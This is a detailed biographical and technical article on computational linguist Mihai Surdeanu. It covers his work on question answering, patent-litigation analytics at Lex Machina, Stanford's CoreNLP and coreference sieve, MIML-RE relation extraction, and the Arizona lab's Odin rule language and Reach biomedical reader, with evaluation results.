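# Mihai Surdeanu: career and research in natural language processing

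## Who is Mihai Surdeanu, and what path did his career take?

Mihai Surdeanu is a professor of computer science at the University of Arizona. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with analysing or producing human language, and most of his work is on software that extracts facts from ordinary prose. He has done this work in universities and companies, on patent lawsuits, questions posted to a website and papers about cancer biology. On his own page, he gives his main interest as interpretable models, which are systems that can explain a decision in terms a person understands. He also holds a courtesy appointment in linguistics and cognitive science and, according to his University of Arizona faculty profile, *Mihai Surdeanu*, a professorship in the BIO5 Institute.

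Such software is useful because biomedical papers are published faster than any team of people can read them. PubMed, an index of biomedical publications, has added more than a million papers a year since 2010, according to Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega's *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2024). In a project that included their group, machine reading found roughly ten times as many protein signalling pathways as the databases that human curators maintain. Only 60 to 80% of the extracted interactions were correct, which they see as a good reason not to rely on machines alone.

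### From a sentence to a record

Information extraction turns free text into structured records of entities, relations and events. Take the sentence "Honoré de Balzac died in France." A person understands it at once, but to a database it is a string of characters. An extraction system first finds the entities and gives each a type: Balzac is a person, France a place. It then decides which relation, if any, the sentence states between them, and this step is relation extraction. The result is a row that a computer can search, count and combine with others:

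| Person | Relation | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Honoré de Balzac | Died | France |

The second step is the hard one, as Surdeanu, Tibshirani, Nallapati and Manning illustrated with this pair of names in a 2012 paper. A sentence that mentions Balzac and France may report his birth, his death, a relation the system has no label for, or no relation at all. For example, "Balzac set many of his novels in France" contains both names but doesn't say where he was born or died.

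Events work in a similar way. *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "KRAS activates p53". A system can record this as an activation, with KRAS as the controller and p53 as the thing it controls.

### Dallas and Barcelona

Surdeanu received his PhD in computer science from Southern Methodist University in Dallas in 2001. Both his University of Arizona department page and *Assoc.Prof.Dr.Eng. Mihai Surdeanu*, a staff listing at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania, give that date. The listing credits him with more than 90 peer-reviewed articles and describes his post in Arizona, but it mentions no duties in Cluj and no degree from there. Neither page says where he studied before his doctorate.

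His first papers were about computer systems rather than language. In 2000 he published a design for a distributed Java Virtual Machine, software that lets a Java program run across several networked computers as if they shared one memory. Two years later, Surdeanu, Moldovan and Harabagiu published a distributed design for question answering. A question-answering system needs more time and hardware than a search engine because it returns a short answer instead of documents. Their design sent different questions to different machines and also split single questions into parts that several machines handled at once. According to their mathematical model, splitting a question is worthwhile on up to about 90 processors. On a real network of 16 computers under heavy load, their method of distributing questions outperformed two traditional ones.

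Surdeanu was next affiliated with the Technical University of Catalonia in Barcelona. The dates are known only roughly from his papers, the earliest of which reports on an evaluation held in 2004, while others appeared until 2008. His main subject there was semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Labelling systems of the time made many mistakes, but different systems made different ones. Màrquez, Surdeanu, Comas and Turmo (2005) found that a combination of several systems outperformed the best results in that year's international contest on the task. A longer study in 2007 showed that it was best to choose among the systems' answers for each participant in the sentence separately, instead of accepting one system's whole analysis. In 2008 Surdeanu was first author of the paper that set out the contest's new task, a joint analysis of grammar and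 semantic roles.

He also worked on spoken material. Speech transcription software often garbles names, so Comas, Turmo and Surdeanu (2008) built a question-answering system that searched transcripts for sequences that sounded like the words in the question.

### Ranking answers at Yahoo! Research

Surdeanu's industry posts include Yahoo! Research, according to UTCN, and his papers connect him with its Barcelona laboratory in 2008. There he began working on "non-factoid" questions. A factoid question such as "When did Balzac die?" has a short answer that a system can look up, but a non-factoid question such as "Why does bread go stale?" needs a paragraph, and many different paragraphs would do. The system therefore ranks candidate answers, aiming to put a good one first.

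Such a ranker needs many questions paired with good answers, and paying people to write them is expensive. Surdeanu, Ciaramita and Zaragoza instead used Yahoo! Answers, a site where members of the public answered one another's questions. They trained ranking models on these pairs and tested whether it helped to analyze word senses, names, sentence grammar, and the semantic roles from Surdeanu's earlier work.

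In the full account, published in 2011, a combination of linguistic features improved two measures by 14 to 21%, depending on the settings. The first, precision at rank one, is the share of questions for which the top answer is right. The second, mean reciprocal rank, gives each question a score of 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. The gains are relative, so a 14% gain would lift a score of 0.50 to 0.57. The result mattered because it was still unclear whether elaborate linguistic features were worth using in large-scale search, and the three authors counted it among the most compelling evidence so far that they were.

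With the same two colleagues and Katja Filippova, Surdeanu also built a system in 2009 that summarised financial news about a single company. It was designed for readers who already knew the company, and picked out sentences that were new and might be relevant to the next day's share price.

### Stanford and Lex Machina

Surdeanu moved from Barcelona to Stanford University, where he was a research scientist in the NLP group. He began publishing with Christopher Manning, a professor there, in 2010. He helped build CoreNLP, a widely used toolkit for analysing text, and the relation-extraction model behind the Balzac example. He also worked for Lex Machina, a company that grew out of the university.

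Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had started the project in 2006 as the Intellectual Property Litigation Clearinghouse, a joint effort of the law school and the computer science department. IEEE Spectrum's *Supercharging Patent Lawyers With AI* quotes him as saying that the industry was debating how to fix the patent system without "actual evidence". The evidence was in court filings that anyone could in theory read, but nobody could consider millions of pages together. Lex Machina built a database of these filings, which a company facing a patent suit could use to look up how a judge had ruled in similar cases, which lawyers did well against a given opponent, and how long such cases took. The database came to cover more than 130,000 cases, and a subscription cost around $50,000 a year. LexisNexis later bought the company.

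Building it was a problem in information extraction. Each court's website had a different variant of electronic filing, so the team wrote a separate program to collect documents from each. Joshua Walker, the first chief executive, told IEEE Spectrum that the courts had labeled more than half of all cases with the wrong final outcome. People spent about 100,000 hours sorting and correcting the records before software could take over. The software then had to distinguish a judge's summary judgment, which decides all or part of a case, from a minor filing that merely mentions one. To do this, the company developed rules, a sort of legal grammar. A legal analyst repeatedly checked and corrected the output, and an engineer adjusted the program each time.

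Sources differ on Surdeanu's title there. He calls himself chief scientist, *IEEE Spectrum* calls him a former chief technology officer, and a talk notice in the University of Arizona's *Events & News* calls him lead researcher and CTO. All three titles put him in charge of technical work. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that existing machine-learning methods did poorly on litigation data and that even names were a challenge. A program must learn that IBM, IBM Corp. and International Business Machines are one company, and one law firm in the database appeared under 89 spellings.

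Two research papers show his contributions in more detail. In 2011 Surdeanu, Nallapati, Gregory, Walker and Manning tried to estimate the risk each party faced in an intellectual property lawsuit, using the past and current behaviour of those involved but no information about the merits. Their model predicted the outcomes of concurrent cases jointly, so that an estimate for one could inform the others. On more than 4,200 lawsuits it was right 64% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 52% of the time, so a party's history helps predict how it will fare, but not accurately enough to rely on in a lawsuit.

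The second paper, which Surdeanu and Jeruss published in 2013, had a firmer result. It dealt with patent monetisation entities, companies that hold patents and sue over them but sell no product that uses them; critics call many of them patent trolls. Recent studies had put their share of US patent suits at 22% in 2007 and 40% in 2011. The classifier looked at how a plaintiff litigated, which patents it asserted and what presence it had on the web, and it separated these entities from operating companies with an F1 score of 85%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*, the share of flagged items that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of right items that the system flags):

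F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The measure penalizes indiscriminate strategies. A program that flagged every suit filed in 2011 would have perfect recall but only 40% precision, for an F1 of about 57%.

### Arizona

Surdeanu probably moved to Arizona in 2012. He was there by 11 January 2013, when he advertised for postdoctoral researchers to work under "Professors Mihai Surdeanu and Paul Cohen" (Surdeanu, 2013, *POSTDOCTORAL POSITION at University of Arizona*). He began in the School of Information: Science, Technology and Arts, where the University of Arizona talk notice lists him as a new associate professor, and later moved to computer science. In the talk, which drew on both of his previous jobs, he argued that low-quality text, such as the answers people post online, becomes useful training material once a system converts it into a representation of its meaning.

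Published accounts differ on Surdeanu's current rank. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, lists him as an associate professor on its author page, *Mihai Surdeanu*, as does the author note in his 2024 textbook. His University of Arizona profile, which includes courses up to spring 2026, lists him as a professor, as do his department page and the university's *Mihai Surdeanu, PhD*. The university's pages should take precedence because it employs him, but they don't date the promotion. He was still an associate professor in November 2017, and the textbook note suggests he was promoted after 2023, though authors often write such notes long before a book comes out. He is a full professor in computer science but remains an associate professor in the university's cognitive science programme, which adds to the confusion.

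The November 2017 date comes from Tech Launch Arizona's *UA Startup Licenses Natural Language Processing Algorithm* (2017), which announced that the university had licensed extraction software to a startup, Lum.AI. It names Surdeanu as lead inventor, with Gustave Hahn-Powell, then a doctoral student, and Marco Antonio Valenzuela-Escárcega, then a postdoctoral researcher. The software came out of cancer research, where matching the genetic changes in a tumour to the right drugs can mean searching millions of papers. It uses the grammar of each sentence to find how things relate, whereas a keyword search finds only that two words occur together. By the time of the announcement, the company had also begun applying the software to soil health research with the Soil Health Institute and three scientific societies.

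Surdeanu spoke for Lum.AI in the announcement and described plans to extend the software to Spanish and Portuguese. Tech Launch Arizona's *Lum.AI, LLC* lists him as one of six university inventors and the company as active. Neither page gives him a position at the company, so "inventor" is the safest description of his role. His role at another company, PitchVantage, is even less clear. PitchVantage's *Dr. Mihai Surdeanu* lists him as a team member and recounts his academic career, but does not state what he does there.

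### Teaching and the textbook

The College of Science gave Surdeanu its Distinguished Early Career Teaching Award in autumn 2018. He has most regularly taught a course on text retrieval and web search, and has also taught statistical NLP, algorithms for NLP and advanced topics in artificial intelligence. In 2019, he and six co-authors won the prize for best demonstration at a leading NLP conference for a system that searches and assembles causal claims from text. In June of that year, a proposal by Surdeanu and colleagues was one of 32, out of 800, to reach the second phase of a National Science Foundation competition for research ideas, according to the University of Arizona's *Mihai Surdeanu Advances in National Science Foundation's Idea Competition* (2019).

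Surdeanu's textbook with Valenzuela-Escárcega grew out of the classroom, where they had watched students without a machine-learning background get lost in theoretical books. They had also seen students misuse software because practical books had taught them too little theory. Their book therefore alternates chapters of theory with chapters of working code. It is written for experts in other fields, such as political scientists with transcripts to process or biomedical researchers with papers to mine.

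The book opens with a children's story in which a butterfly helps a little monkey look for her mother and leads her to an elephant, a snake and a spider before finding the right animal. The butterfly acts as a classifier. It uses features (size, colour, whether there is a tail), which a computer would store as numbers, to choose between two labels, "my mom" and "not my mom". The authors then build the perceptron, a neural network with a single artificial neuron, which gives each feature a weight. When the perceptron wrongly rejects an example, it adds that example's feature values to the weights, which makes it more likely to accept a similar one next time. Later chapters work up to the transformer, the design behind large language models, and have the reader program a translator between English and Romanian.

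The introduction also presents objections by the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis to the methods the book teaches. The first is that deep learning is opaque: a network may learn a task well while nobody can tell what it has learned, so errors and biases come to light only after people use it in, say, medical diagnosis.

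## What did he help build at Stanford?

The systems Surdeanu helped build at Stanford mostly predate the spread of neural networks through NLP, so the criticism of opacity applies less to them. The CoreNLP toolkit prepares text for analysis and includes rules for coreference, which means identifying the expressions that refer to the same thing. A separate relation-extraction model uses the toolkit's output to learn how to fill a database with facts. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund the research on coreference and relations through its Machine Reading Program.

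### CoreNLP

CoreNLP is a pipeline. A text goes in as a string of characters, and programs called annotators each add one kind of information to it. Their order matters because many of them need earlier results. For example, a parser can't work out the grammar of a sentence until another program has found where the sentence ends. An older manual by the Stanford NLP Group uses this sample:

> Stanford University is located in California. It is a great university.

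If every annotator does its job correctly, the sample gains these layers:

| Annotator | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Divides the characters into 13 tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
| Sentence splitter | Groups the tokens into two sentences |
| Part-of-speech tagger | Marks "California" as a proper noun and "great" as an adjective |
| Lemmatiser | Gives each word its base form, such as "be" for "is" |
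| Named-entity recogniser | Labels "Stanford University" an organisation and "California" a location |
| Parser | Finds the grammar of each sentence, including its subject |
| Coreference resolver | Links "It" to "Stanford University" |

Without the last step, a program collecting facts about Stanford would find none in the second sentence. The resolver needs the parser because "It" could also refer to California. The rules described below try the subject of the previous sentence first, so they consider Stanford before California.

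*The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) traces the pipeline to 2006. Until then, members of the Stanford group had written special code whenever they wanted to combine their language programs. The new design gave every annotator the same interface, so a user could add one without rewriting the rest. In 2009, the group made the software easier for outsiders to run, initially for a grant project with several institutions. The Stanford NLP Group's *Release History* dates the first public release of the whole package to 1 November 2010, although the parser had been available since 2002.

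In their 2014 paper, Manning and colleagues attribute the toolkit's wide use mainly to its simplicity. A newcomer needed only a little Java to use it, whereas the larger frameworks UIMA and GATE took some study. CoreNLP also came with analysis components that worked without adjustment, while a basic download of UIMA contained none. It did not spread work over many machines, because the developers reasoned that an organisation with enough text to need this probably had its own way of doing it. They also credit clear licensing, some attention to documentation and their efforts to answer users' questions. They concede that it is hard to show what causes a project to succeed. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from the developers themselves, and they did not test it against similar toolkits that failed.

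The paper lists six authors (Christopher Manning, Surdeanu, John Bauer, Jenny Finkel, Steven Bethard and David McClosky) without specifying what each contributed. Surdeanu probably did not design the 2006 version, since he was publishing from Barcelona at the time. He is most clearly connected with the coreference resolver, which implements research he co-authored. By the time the paper came out, he had moved to Arizona, where his group built more software on top of the toolkit.

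CoreNLP's developers still maintain it but no longer change it much. Version 4.5.10, from June 2025, dropped a pattern-learning package because the package depended on a search library with a security flaw. The change log shows that Manning moved the code to a newer version of Java in November 2025, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records further changes in January 2026. The Stanford NLP Group lists eight supported languages. Ecosyste.ms also counts about 10,000 stars, which are bookmarks left by programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

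### The coreference sieve

Most coreference systems around 2010 judged each pair of expressions with a single function that combined all the available clues. Raghunathan, Lee and colleagues, in *A Multi-Pass Sieve for Coreference Resolution*, argued that this let many weak clues outweigh a strong one. Their example was a news transcript that mentions "the israelis", then "we" (the news organisation), and further on "israel". The first two expressions are close together and both plural, so most systems would wrongly link them.

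Their alternative, published in 2010, first links "the israelis" to "israel", because a country's name and the word for its people are a very reliable match. The two expressions then share their attributes, so the pair counts as a country. Because a country is inanimate, a later rule can't add "we" to the pair.

The sieve applies several sets of rules, from most to least precise, and each set goes through the whole document before the next one starts. A rule that finds no good match for an expression leaves it for a later rule. For expressions it has already linked, the system combines information such as gender, number and whether they refer to something living.

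Lee, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules*, take a short story through the finished version, which has ten sets of rules. It opens with "John is a musician. He played a new song." A girl is listening to the song, and the story ends: "It is my favorite," John said to her. The system first marks 11 expressions that might refer to something, then links them in this order:

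| Rules | Links they make |
|---|---|
| Speaker of a quotation | "my" and the John who is speaking |
| Identical wording | this John and the John of the opening sentence |
| Reliable grammatical patterns | "John" and "a musician"; "It" and "my favorite" |
| Same main noun | "a new song" and "the song" |
| Pronouns | "He" and John; "It" and the song; "her" and the girl |

The other rules make no links in this story. The speaker rule links "my" before the pronoun rules run. If the pronoun rules had run first, they might well have linked "my" to the girl, since pronouns usually refer to something already mentioned and she comes earlier in the text.

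Because the early rules are strict, they miss many links. On the development data for the seven-pass 2010 version, 97% of the links made by the exact-match rule were right (precision), but it found only 15% of the links it should have (recall). After six passes, precision had fallen to 89% and recall had risen to 29%. The pronoun rules then raised recall to 51%, with precision at 80%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether applying the rules in order improved the results. Their full system scored 59.3 on development data, compared with 53.0 when they applied the same rules all at once. When they kept the order but stopped linked expressions from sharing attributes, the score was 55.9. They had chosen the order largely by linguistic intuition, and letting a program choose it improved the score by only 0.1.

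The public test was the CoNLL-2011 shared task, a contest in which research groups ran their systems on the same documents. As Lee, Peirsman and colleagues (2011), in *Stanford’s Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task*, report, the sieve came first in both tracks:

| Track | Sieve | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (organisers' resources only) | 57.8 | 56.0 |
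| Open (any resources) | 58.3 | 55.7 |

These scores are averages of three versions of F1. The margins were modest, but the closest competing systems in the closed track were trained on documents in which people had marked the right answers, whereas the sieve's rules needed no such training. The team had also written rules that looked up synonyms and aliases in WordNet, Wikipedia and Freebase (a public database of facts), but left them out of the contest entry because they slightly lowered the score on development data.

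The winning system still made many mistakes. The team examined 115 of them for the 2013 article. Avoiding about 42% of these would have required an understanding of meaning or context that the rules lacked, and another 29% involved pronouns. In one sentence about the laws of "the land" and the headquarters of the ANC, the system wrongly treated the headquarters as belonging to the land.

Other groups soon adopted the method. In the 2012 contest, which covered English, Chinese and Arabic, six of the 15 systems used the sieve, including the best one for each language. The winner in English and Arabic used it to propose links, which a trained model then ranked. The winner in Chinese needed only four changes to the English rules. By then, the sieve did best in combination with machine learning. CoreNLP still includes it, but the main example in the Stanford NLP Group's later documentation uses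 a neural method.

Surdeanu was the fifth author of all three sieve papers and shares the credit with many others. Heeyoung Lee, Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky also worked on all three, Karthik Raghunathan led the first, and Angel Chang and Yves Peirsman joined for the later two. The team started from code by Jenny Finkel that reimplemented much of an earlier system. The idea of applying the most precise rules first goes back to a 1995 dissertation by Breck Baldwin.

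### Learning relations from a database

Surdeanu had a more prominent role in Stanford's work on knowledge base population, and was first author of the paper on Stanford's 2011 entry in the annual contest on this task. In the contest, a system receives the name of a person or organisation and searches a large document collection for facts about it, such as employers or alternative names. The contest data he used covered 41 relations, and paying people to label enough sentences for each would have been expensive. Stanford instead used distant supervision, which creates training data automatically by matching known facts to sentences that mention the same entities.

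As the Balzac example showed, though, a matching sentence may not state the fact. Suppose a database records that he was born in France and that he died there. A search for sentences containing both names might find these:

| Sentence | Relation it states |
|---|---|
| Balzac was born in France. | BornIn |
| Honoré de Balzac died in France. | Died |
| Balzac set many of his novels in France. | Neither |

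The simplest form of distant supervision labels every sentence with every fact about the pair. Here it would produce six training examples, only two of them correct. Most earlier systems, including Stanford's own 2011 entry, made some similar simplification and then trained an ordinary classifier.

In *Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction* (2012), Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues instead treated the right label for each sentence as unknown. As in the Balzac example, a pair of names can occur in several sentences (the "instances" of the title) and have several relations (the "labels"). Their model, MIML-RE, handles these complications in two layers.

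The lower layer is a single classifier that takes one sentence at a time and assigns it a hidden label, either one of the known relations or "none". It uses features such as the words in the two names and the grammatical path between them.

The upper layer has a separate classifier for each relation, which decides whether that relation holds for the pair. Each classifier uses only the labels the sentences received, not the sentences themselves. One of its features records whether at least one sentence has that relation's label. The others record which labels occur alongside it, so the classifier can learn that some relations tend to go together and others exclude each other. If one sentence is labeled as saying that two people are married and another as saying that one of them is the other's birthplace, the upper layer can reject the second label.

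For one pair of names, the model's joint probability is:

p(**y**, **z** | **x**) = ∏ₘ p(zₘ | xₘ) × ∏ᵣ p(yᵣ | **z**)

Here xₘ is a sentence that mentions the pair, zₘ is its hidden label, and yᵣ is 1 if relation r holds for the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The bold letters stand for all the x, z or y values together. The product over sentences measures how well the hidden labels fit the text, and the product over relations measures how well those labels account for the relations recorded in the database. Each classifier has its own weights, learned during training.

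If the hidden labels were known, fitting the weights would be easy, and good weights would make it easy to guess the labels. Training has neither at the start, so it alternates between them:

1. An ordinary classifier, trained on the noisy data, makes a first guess at the label of every sentence.
2. With the weights fixed, the program goes through the sentences for each pair and gives each one the label that makes the joint probability highest, leaving the other labels as they are.
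3. The program treats these labels as correct and refits all the classifiers by logistic regression, a standard statistical method.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

The database can change which label a sentence gets in step 2. As an invented example, suppose the lower layer gives "Honoré de Balzac died in France" a probability of 0.5 for LivedIn and 0.4 for Died. The database lists Died for this pair but not LivedIn, so the product over relations might be 0.1 with the LivedIn label and 0.6 with Died. Multiplying the two numbers for each label gives 0.05 for LivedIn and 0.24 for Died, so the sentence gets the right label even though the lower layer gave LivedIn a higher probability.

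The program changes one label at a time because there are too many combinations to try. With 41 relations and "none" to choose from, ten sentences have about 17 quadrillion possible labellings. Training can settle on a poor solution this way, so the first guess matters. A classifier might also repeat labels it has memorised, so Surdeanu and his colleagues split the training data and had each classifier label only pairs it had not trained on.

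Another weakness is that the model counts a relation as false for a pair whenever the database doesn't list it, even though the database may just be incomplete. Stanford's 2011 system had been more careful, counting a relation as false only if the database gave a different answer for the same person or organisation.

Surdeanu and colleagues tested the model on two datasets. Sebastian Riedel and colleagues had made one in 2010, and the Stanford team assembled the other mainly from the knowledge base population (KBP) contests.

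| | Riedel | KBP |
|---|---|---|
| Source of known facts | Freebase | Wikipedia infoboxes |
| Text | *New York Times* | News, blogs, transcripts and Wikipedia |
| Relations in training data | 4,700 | 183,062 |
| Relations in test data | 1,950 | 3,334 |
| Training pairs with more than one label | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Mentions that don't state the relation | up to 31% | up to 39% |

The KBP data provided a fairer test because experts had annotated its test answers comprehensively. Freebase has many gaps, so scoring against it marks some correct answers as wrong.

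The team used three baselines. Mintz++ was the team's improved version of simple distant supervision, and it also supplied the first guess in training. Riedel's model allowed for irrelevant sentences but gave each pair only one relation. A 2011 model by Raphael Hoffmann and colleagues allowed several relations per pair, but accepted any relation that at least one sentence appeared to state.

On the Riedel data, MIML-RE was 2 to 15 percentage points more precise than Riedel's model at the same recall. It was up to 5 points more precise than Hoffmann's model over most of the recall range, but less precise at the lowest and highest recall. On the KBP data, it consistently outperformed the team's reimplementation of Hoffmann's model.

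MIML-RE's best F1 score was only slightly more than 1 point higher than that of Mintz++ on the Riedel data, and 3 points higher on the KBP data. The gap in precision was larger at certain levels of recall on the Riedel data, where MIML-RE was up to 25 points more precise. Mintz++, a well-built simple system, thus already provided much of the benefit of distant supervision.

Learning which relations go together also had a limited effect. It added about 1 point of F1 at the higher-recall end of the Riedel results and less on KBP, probably because so few KBP pairs had more than one relation. It helped more on Riedel test pairs that appeared in at least ten sentences:

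| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann (reimplemented) | 48.6 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Mintz++ | 43.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| MIML-RE without links between relations | 56.1 | 32.5 | 41.1 |
| MIML-RE | 64.8 | 31.6 | 42.6 |

Mexico City shows where the extra precision came from. Without links between relations, the model correctly labeled the city an administrative division of Mexico but also labeled it as containing the country. The full model had learned that these two relations are incompatible and dropped the false one. This is good evidence that the upper layer worked as intended, but the subset held only about 2% of the test pairs, and 90 of those had a known relation. Even on this subset, the model missed about two thirds of the relations it should have found.

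The Stanford NLP Group released the code needed to reproduce the results, including its version of Hoffmann's model. MIML-RE, the 2012 model, relied on features that people had designed. From about 2015, neural networks overtook it by learning their own features from the text. Later networks also learned how much weight to give each sentence about a pair, which was a new way to handle sentences that don't state the fact.

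## What has his Arizona lab built, and who paid for it?

In Arizona, Surdeanu's group kept building systems from readable rules while much of the field turned to neural networks. The group's two largest systems are Reach, which extracts protein interactions from biomedical papers, and Eidos, which extracts causal claims about subjects such as hunger and migration. DARPA was the main funder, with two grants totalling about $8.3 million. It had also helped fund his research at Stanford.

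### The lab and its software

At the Computational Language Understanding (CLU) Lab, faculty, students and research programmers from computer science, linguistics and the School of Information build systems that extract meaning from text. The University of Pittsburgh's *Computational Language Understanding Lab (CLU Lab)* lists applications ranging from cancer pathways to multiple-choice science exams.

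Surdeanu developed the lab's rule language, Odin, with Marco Valenzuela-Escárcega and Gus Hahn-Powell. Clayton Morrison, of the School of Information, worked on identifying the biological context of an interaction, such as the species or type of cell, and on judging which papers are relevant to a question. Steven Bethard, a co-author of the CoreNLP paper, worked on finding when and where a causal claim applies. Rebecca Sharp was the first author of the paper on Eidos.

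The lab's main code library, "processors", contains Odin, general machine-learning programs, and two parsers that work out how the parts of a longer text relate, such as whether one clause gives the reason for another. Users can analyse sentences with CoreNLP or with the lab's own alternative, CluProcessor. The choice matters legally because, as the CLU Lab explains, CoreNLP is under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes software built on it to share the code, while Odin and the main library are under the more permissive Apache licence. In late 2024 the library had 418 stars on GitHub, so its following was far smaller than CoreNLP's.

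### A rule in Odin

An Odin rule describes a grammatical pattern and names the parts to extract. Take the sentence "CTCF activates FOXA1", where both names are proteins. A parser links the verb to its subject, CTCF, with the label *nsubj*, and to its direct object, FOXA1, with the label *dobj*. The following rule uses the syntax set out by Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and Surdeanu (2015), in *Description of the Odin Event Extraction Framework and Rule Language*:

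```
- name: activation
  label: [Activation, Event]
  pattern: |
    trigger = [lemma=activate & tag=/^V/]
    controller: Protein = nsubj
    controlled: Protein = dobj
```

The trigger line finds any form of the verb "activate". Odin then follows the two grammatical links from the verb, and accepts the words at the other end only if an earlier rule has labelled them as proteins. The result is a record:

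| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | Activation |
| Trigger | activates |
| Controller | CTCF |
| Controlled | FOXA1 |

The rule also works on "CTCF, which binds DNA, strongly activates FOXA1", because the extra words leave the subject and object unchanged. It extracts nothing from "CTCF activates transcription", since transcription isn't a protein. It would miss "FOXA1 is activated by CTCF", because the parser labels the subject of a passive verb differently, so passive sentences need a separate rule.

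Odin applies its rules to each sentence repeatedly until they find nothing new, so one rule can use another's results. The manual's example is "The phosphorylation of MEK by RAS inhibits the ubiquitination of TGF." One rule records the phosphorylation, which attaches a phosphate group to a protein, and another records the ubiquitination, which attaches a small protein called ubiquitin. A third rule then records that the first change inhibits the second. Because parsers make mistakes, a rule can also match a sequence of words without using the grammar.

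According to the manual, rules are useful because people can read them, correct them and adapt them quickly to a new subject. Rules were common in industry at the time, but academic researchers largely ignored them, perhaps partly because there was no standard language for writing them. The drawback is that somebody has to anticipate the many ways an author might phrase the same fact.

### How Reach reads a paper

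Reach was part of DARPA's Big Mechanism programme, which aimed to help people assemble scientific knowledge into causal models of complicated systems. *Automated detection of discourse segment and experimental types* says the programme focused on molecular signalling in cancer and divided the work into reading papers, assembling the results and reasoning about them. Surdeanu was principal investigator of the Reach grant, listed in Morrison's *Curriculum Vitae* at $3,630,769 for 2014 to 2018. According to the University of Arizona's *Collaborating With Computers To Improve Cancer Treatment* (2018), the team included the Arizona biologists Ryan Gutenkunst and Guang Yao, and Emek Demir, a computational biologist at Oregon Health & Science University.

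A signalling pathway is a chain of interactions through which molecules in a cell pass on a signal. To find the links in such chains, Reach takes each paper through these steps:

1. CoreNLP splits and parses the text. The team adjusted this step for biology, so that "GAP-mediated" becomes separate words and Reach can tell that the protein GAP drives the reaction.
2. Reach finds the names of proteins, chemicals and other entities, using databases and a trained model. It links each name to a database entry, such as Q02750 for the protein MEK1.
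3. Odin rules find simple events, such as the phosphorylation of a protein.
4. Further rules find what promotes or inhibits those events.
5. Reach checks for words that reverse the meaning. "Decreased PTPN13 expression enhances EphrinB1 phosphorylation" might look like evidence that PTPN13 promotes the reaction, but it implies the opposite, so Reach records an inhibition.
6. A version of the Stanford coreference sieve links phrases such as "this protein" to the right name. The original sieve linked too many expressions in biomedical text, so the team removed some of its rules and wrote new ones.

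Each interaction becomes an arrow between two entities in a network. If one paper reports that protein A activates B and another reports that B inhibits C, the network contains a route from A to C that neither paper describes.

All this took only 154 rule templates. The team identified ten common ways of phrasing an event, such as the active ("Smurf1 degrades RhoA"), the passive and the noun phrase ("the degradation of RhoA by Smurf1"). It wrote templates for these and left the verb open, so the same templates could serve many kinds of reaction.

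### How well does it work?

Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues reported two main evaluations in the journal *Database* in 2018. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that evaluated systems for DARPA, ran the first. Teams had a week to process 1,000 papers about Ras, a family of proteins involved in many cancers. MITRE then estimated how many largely correct interactions each team's system produced per day:

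| System | Correct interactions per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 62 | 59% |
| Team 2 | 342 | 23% |
| Team 3 | 110 | 63% |
| Reach with Team 4 | 695 | 49% |
| Reach alone | 486 | 62% |

Reach was almost as precise as the best system and produced more than four times as many correct interactions. However, MITRE scored Reach only in combination with its partner, Team 4, and the Reach team later calculated the last row itself. The precision figures are based on eight to 13 papers per team, and a system could link a protein to the wrong database entry without being penalized. Nobody measured recall, because that would have required people to find every interaction in the papers.

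A smaller test, on phosphorylation events in a public dataset, gives some idea of recall. Reach had a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 56.0%, while TEES, a leading trained system, scored about 84% on both. More than half of the events Reach missed were expressed within a single word, such as "phospho-p38", which it wasn't designed to extract.

The second evaluation tested whether the extracted network was useful to cancer researchers. It used Mutex, an existing algorithm that looks for genetic changes that rarely occur in the same patient. If either of two changes is enough to switch on the same cancer pathway, few patients will have both. Mutex uses a network of known interactions to identify which genes could plausibly act on the same target, which reduces the number of combinations it has to test.

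Mutex had previously used Pathway Commons, a database that people curate by hand and that covers perhaps 1 to 3% of the literature. The team added interactions that Reach had extracted from 1,046,662 open-access papers. (At Reach's average of 4.5 seconds per paper, a computer reading them one at a time would need about 55 days, but the work is easy to divide among machines.) They then ran Mutex on patient data with the combined network, with Pathway Commons alone and with no network. The claim about seven cancers rests on these counts of candidate genes:

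| Cancer | Found only with Reach | Found with Reach and with no network, but not with Pathway Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 7 | 12 |
| Glioblastoma (brain) | 3 | 7 |
| Head and neck | 3 | 2 |
| Lower-grade glioma (brain) | 0 | 14 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 1 | 0 |
| Ovarian | 2 | 0 |
| Pancreatic | 10 | 5 |

Reach therefore led to new candidate genes in six cancers. In the seventh, lower-grade glioma, Mutex found the same 14 genes without any network, so Reach added only a possible explanation of how they are connected. Across all 16 cancers in the results, adding Reach to Pathway Commons increased the number of candidates in five and reduced it in eight, probably because a larger network gives Mutex more combinations to test.

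An outside cancer researcher checked 51 of the resulting hypotheses, such as "GATA3 activates PTEN", and judged 65% of them correct. Of the 21 that Reach had found at least twice, the researcher judged 80% correct. This suggests that repetition is a useful filter, although 21 is a small sample.

"Correct" here meant that the literature supported the hypothesis. The check tested Reach's reading and did not establish that any of the genes drives cancer, which would take laboratory experiments. The paper's title says that machine reading "discovers" new mechanisms, but calling them candidates would be safer. The University of Arizona described Reach's precision as approaching that of a human cancer researcher, but neither evaluation tested a human reader.

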